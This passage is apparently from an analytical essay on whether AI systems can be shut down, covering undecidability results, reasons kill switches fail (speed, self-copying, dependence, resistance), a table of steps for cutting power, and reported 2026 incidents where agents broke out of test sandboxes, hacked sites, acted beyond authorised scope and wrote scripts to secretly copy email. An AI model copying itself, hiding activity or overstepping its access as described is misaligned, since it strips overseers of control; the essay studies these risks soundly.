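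The proof therefore rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and no harmless ones. It doesn't rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it can't prove harmless. But it will also block many harmless programs, so the trade-off between safety and usefulness returns.

Alfonseca and colleagues think a cautious checker would be useless for superintelligence. Engineers can prove things about restricted types of program, such as those that schedule trains, but a machine meant to solve society's hardest problems would, they argue, need to run any program and respond to the state of the whole world. They may be right, but this is a prediction about what such machines will need and doesn't follow from the theorem. They also note that billions of programs already run on networked computers without any proof of safety, and people are reasonably confident that opening an app won't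 start a nuclear war. They doubt that anyone can assume the same "practical safety" for a superintelligent machine.

Their other example is the busy beaver, the program that writes the most marks on a blank tape before it stops, among all programs of a given size. No general method can identify busy beavers, but people can sometimes settle a particular case. When Alfonseca and colleagues wrote, the record for programs with five internal states was one that stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and nobody knew whether another could beat it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none could. But this program was tiny, the proof took decades of work, and the busy beaver with six states is still unknown.

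Engineers could build machines from parts they have already proved safe, instead of checking arbitrary programs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple version, in which a second program checks every output of a neural network and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system then never produces an output that the checking program would reject, whatever the network has learned.

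An agent complicates this because it runs a model repeatedly, with no guarantee that it will stop. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it to stop after a fixed number of steps. This would make its behaviour checkable in principle, although the check could take impractically long. They acknowledge that the main difficulty is writing the judge. A judge that could recognise every kind of harm would solve most of the problem by itself, while one that checked only for known dangers would have the same gaps as a penalty.

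The theorem also bears on LeCun's idea of a second machine that polices the first. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that people can't use one AI to *guarantee* that another poses no catastrophic risk. LeCun's second machine might not need to offer a guarantee, since police officers reduce crime without being able to predict it. How much it would help depends on how much harm the first machine could do if the second failed to stop it once.

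### Why a switch may fail

Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked an AI researcher whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The researcher's answer became the essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which examines what makes any system hard to turn off rather than a machine's possible goals.

One problem is speed. A car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 46 metres in the second and a half before its driver's foot reaches the brake, however good the brakes are. With a 35-second delay, a thousand agents each sending one request a second would send another 35,000 requests after somebody had decided to stop them. The delay is much longer if nobody notices the danger. People can't smell carbon monoxide, for example, so they may not know to switch off a boiler that is leaking it.

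Copying also makes a program harder to shut down, because deleting one copy leaves the others. If a program copied itself once a day, and every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 of them after ten days. Deleting 99% of them would leave about ten, which could grow to about 10,000 in another ten days. Even in ordinary software, engineers build in redundancy so that a service survives when one machine loses power, which makes the service harder to turn off.

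People may also depend on the thing they want to turn off. A council can close a cracked bridge, but if it's the only bridge in town, ambulances will have to take a 40-minute detour. According to the essay, this kind of pressure is likely to arrive before the others with AI, and emotional attachment will matter perhaps as much as economic need. People who regard a chatbot as a friend may object strongly to switching it off. Owners can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a weaker system ready to take over.

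A system may also resist. The essay lists weapons, hacking, propaganda and legal protection among a machine's possible defences, and notes that a defence can deter people without being used. Most people could knock down a wasps' nest with a broom, for example, but leave it alone because they expect to be stung. The shutdown experiments on language models are weak evidence for this kind of resistance, since confusion or attempts to finish a task can explain most of what the models did.

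Finally, people may disagree about who should decide whether to shut an AI system down. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's own head of technology should make that decision when a company uses software with a built-in agent.

Of these failures, only resistance requires a machine that acts to protect itself. A perfectly corrigible machine could still be hard to switch off because it was too fast or because a city relied on it, much as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory was ruined by a machine that would have stopped at once. Solving the shutdown problem would therefore leave most of these failures in place. The other failures also become more dangerous if a machine does resist, because a capable one could deliberately copy itself or encourage people to depend on it.

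Stopping a machine may not undo what it has started. Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to a bank's system. If the owner then shuts the agent down, the payment may still go through.

### Cutting the electricity

In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) examine what would happen if the American authorities tried to stop a system by cutting its power. They treat this as the last of six steps because it's the least precise and the most expensive.

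| Step | Who has to act | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the problem | The developer or the company using the system | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| Disconnect it and cancel its passwords | The developer or a cloud provider | It has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's computers |
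| Shut down the building | The data centre's operator | The operator refuses or doesn't answer, and a court order takes time |
| Force others to cut its connections | Internet companies | One missed connection may be enough, and the legal powers are untested |
| Cut the electricity | A utility, the grid operator or the government | Backup power keeps the building running, or the system uses computers abroad |

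The last step is weaker than it sounds because data centres have their own backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could legally cut an AI's electricity quickly. Finding the right building could also be hard, since running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so many smaller sites can do it.

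They illustrate this with a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it as an agent on rented computers. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and gives the firm false records so that nothing looks wrong. The model's developer can't stop the agent, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted version.

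Colgan and colleagues set aside civilisational emergencies, in which people might quickly disregard the legal obstacles. They also assume that the agent can't quickly move to other computers. If it can, they think pulling the plug is unlikely to work. Within those limits, their findings count most against the idea that the government could step in if a company didn't. A company that runs its own model on its own computers can act much earlier on the list.

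They also point out that a capable agent working against its owners could cause several of these failures itself, by deceiving the people watching it, getting extra passwords and persuading the operator not to act. Such an agent could plan a series of failures that would be an extraordinary coincidence in a power station.

### Facebook's click-through objective

LeCun also assumed that nobody clever enough to build a very powerful machine would leave out its safeguards. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell's test case was programs that choose what people see on social media to maximise clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, his employer, had stopped doing this several years before, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before the debate. He said it now limited the spread of clickbait and favoured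 posts that friends had shared.

Russell answered that Facebook had stopped because it had chosen the wrong objective. Its platform wasn't very intelligent but was extremely powerful, because it reached billions of people for hours every day. So people had put a bad objective into a powerful machine, which LeCun had said they would have to be stupid to do. LeCun thought the episode was unremarkable, because people correct bad incentives all the time.

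Russell's premise is right, since competent people at a rich company gave a powerful system an objective that they later had to abandon. One of the measures they used after clicks didn't last either. LeCun is right that they could correct the system, and the program did nothing to stop them. But LeCun's method requires somebody to notice the damage, and Russell observed that some damage is much easier to measure than the rest. A government can measure a factory's pollution and tax it, but it's very hard to measure how far a program has changed what people want or believe.

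Russell added that Facebook's system was part of a corporation designed to maximise profit, which "means we cannot switch it off". Facebook's managers could have switched it off quickly but had little reason to, while others who might have wanted it off had no access to the switch.

Bengio worried that correcting mistakes after the fact will work less well as machines and companies become more powerful, because each mistake will do more harm and leave less time to react. Facebook had years to change its objective, but a company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers has much less time.

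### Escapes and pauses in 2026

The events of 2026 are a better test of LeCun's premise than Facebook's news feed, because the systems were agents and their developers had meant to confine them:

- In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and OpenAI contained them and paused some training.
- Anthropic's models also took unauthorised actions on the internet during tests, and Anthropic paused some training too, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported.
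- During the summer, OpenAI agents searching US government websites did things that nobody had asked them to do, and OpenAI warned the agencies, according to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*.
- In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI shut down the run and stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.
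- Later that month, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).
- In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but had never run them, according to Hindustan Times' *Significant loss of control*.

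Containment clearly failed in several of these cases, at two of the world's leading AI companies. Russell said of the July incident that OpenAI had lost control of a big part of its computing infrastructure. One of OpenAI's models got out again two months later, in September, and the company's agents found more ways out when it tested its defences that autumn. These later failures weaken a reply LeCun could make, that an embarrassed company will build better sandboxes.

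One of the flaws found in those tests was in Brotli, a program that compresses data for much of the web. The Straits Times reports that somebody had already corrected the cause in Brotli's source code in February. Nobody knew then that it was a security problem, so Brotli's maintainers hadn't released a new version. The fix protected nobody for months, even though no one had been especially stupid or greedy.

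Some evidence also supports LeCun's side. People did notice these incidents and stop the agents, and the known damage was modest. OpenAI said that the July incident hadn't affected customer data or the operation of its products, and that it involved research models with reduced safeguards. The Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the agencies OpenAI warned, said the agents had accessed no non-public information.

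OpenAI also got faster at noticing problems. The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. In September, its monitors caught the model's behaviour and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. According to NDTV, this led to confusion over whether anyone should stop it, and about two and a half hours passed before somebody shut it down by hand.

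Control Room should help with the mechanical part of that delay. But its 35 seconds start when somebody decides to stop a job, and in September people took much longer than that to decide. Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga raised the same objection to CrowdStrike's kill switch for agents. In Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*, he compared it to a brake, which the driver still has to know when to press.

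These cases don't show how often containment fails, because they include only the escapes that someone noticed. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity, and it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. This suggests that much of that activity went unnoticed at the time.

The incidents also don't show how well containment would hold against a machine determined to stay free. OpenAI described the agents' actions in July as a by-product of trying to solve the test. If agents with no particular interest in escaping could get out, agents that wanted to escape would probably do better. But an agent that doesn't care about hiding is easier to catch, so the incidents may be better evidence of how strong the barriers are than of how good the monitors are.

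### Pressure to keep going

In February 2026, a few months before these incidents, Anthropic revised its safety policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it didn't have adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). When Anthropic did pause some training, Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had also said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

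Anthropic stopped some of its work about six months after dropping the pledge to stop. This counts in favour of LeCun's faith in common sense, since nobody forced the company to. But it paused only part of its training, and the policy change concerns a harder case. A company that is six weeks ahead of its rivals can pause for 11 days and still be more than four weeks ahead. If it pauses for three months while they carry on, it will be about seven weeks behind. A short pause after an accident is therefore much easier to agree to than a long one to solve a research problem such as corrigibility.

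*Can we just pull the plug?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that it's hard to get companies to turn off something that earns them money. It adds that each time companies saw a model plan to steal its own weights, they found a reason to dismiss the case, such as that the test was contrived. The pauses of 2026 are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, but OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused training and internal work and kept selling their existing products. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence, because a new model would have brought in money. No company has yet had to decide whether to withdraw a product that millions of people were paying for and relying on.

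Governments are divided over off switches for AI. In July, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to halt them. In September, California's governor asked experts for recommendations on emergency shutoffs. But President Trump said that month that the country wouldn't be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and he meant to keep it there. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported that the British government cited competition in rejecting calls for a kill switch. The title refers to the argument that a country which stops its own machines remains exposed to everyone else's.

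This argument is reasonable against a country deciding on its own to give up advanced AI. It's much weaker against having an off switch, because a country that can stop its machines doesn't have to stop them until something goes wrong.

Trump has also said that people "always have something to stop them" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*). That is now roughly true of a company's own research models, if somebody notices in time and the model hasn't moved elsewhere. But Colgan and colleagues found no quick legal way for the authorities to cut power to a model that another firm has adapted and runs on rented computers. They also complain that policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision.

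At OpenAI in September, the decision was part of the problem. Companies could address both difficulties with drills, regularly stopping a working system without warning the staff and timing how long it takes. A drill would show whether the switch worked and which services failed without the system. It would also give the staff practice in making the decision before a serious alert came in.
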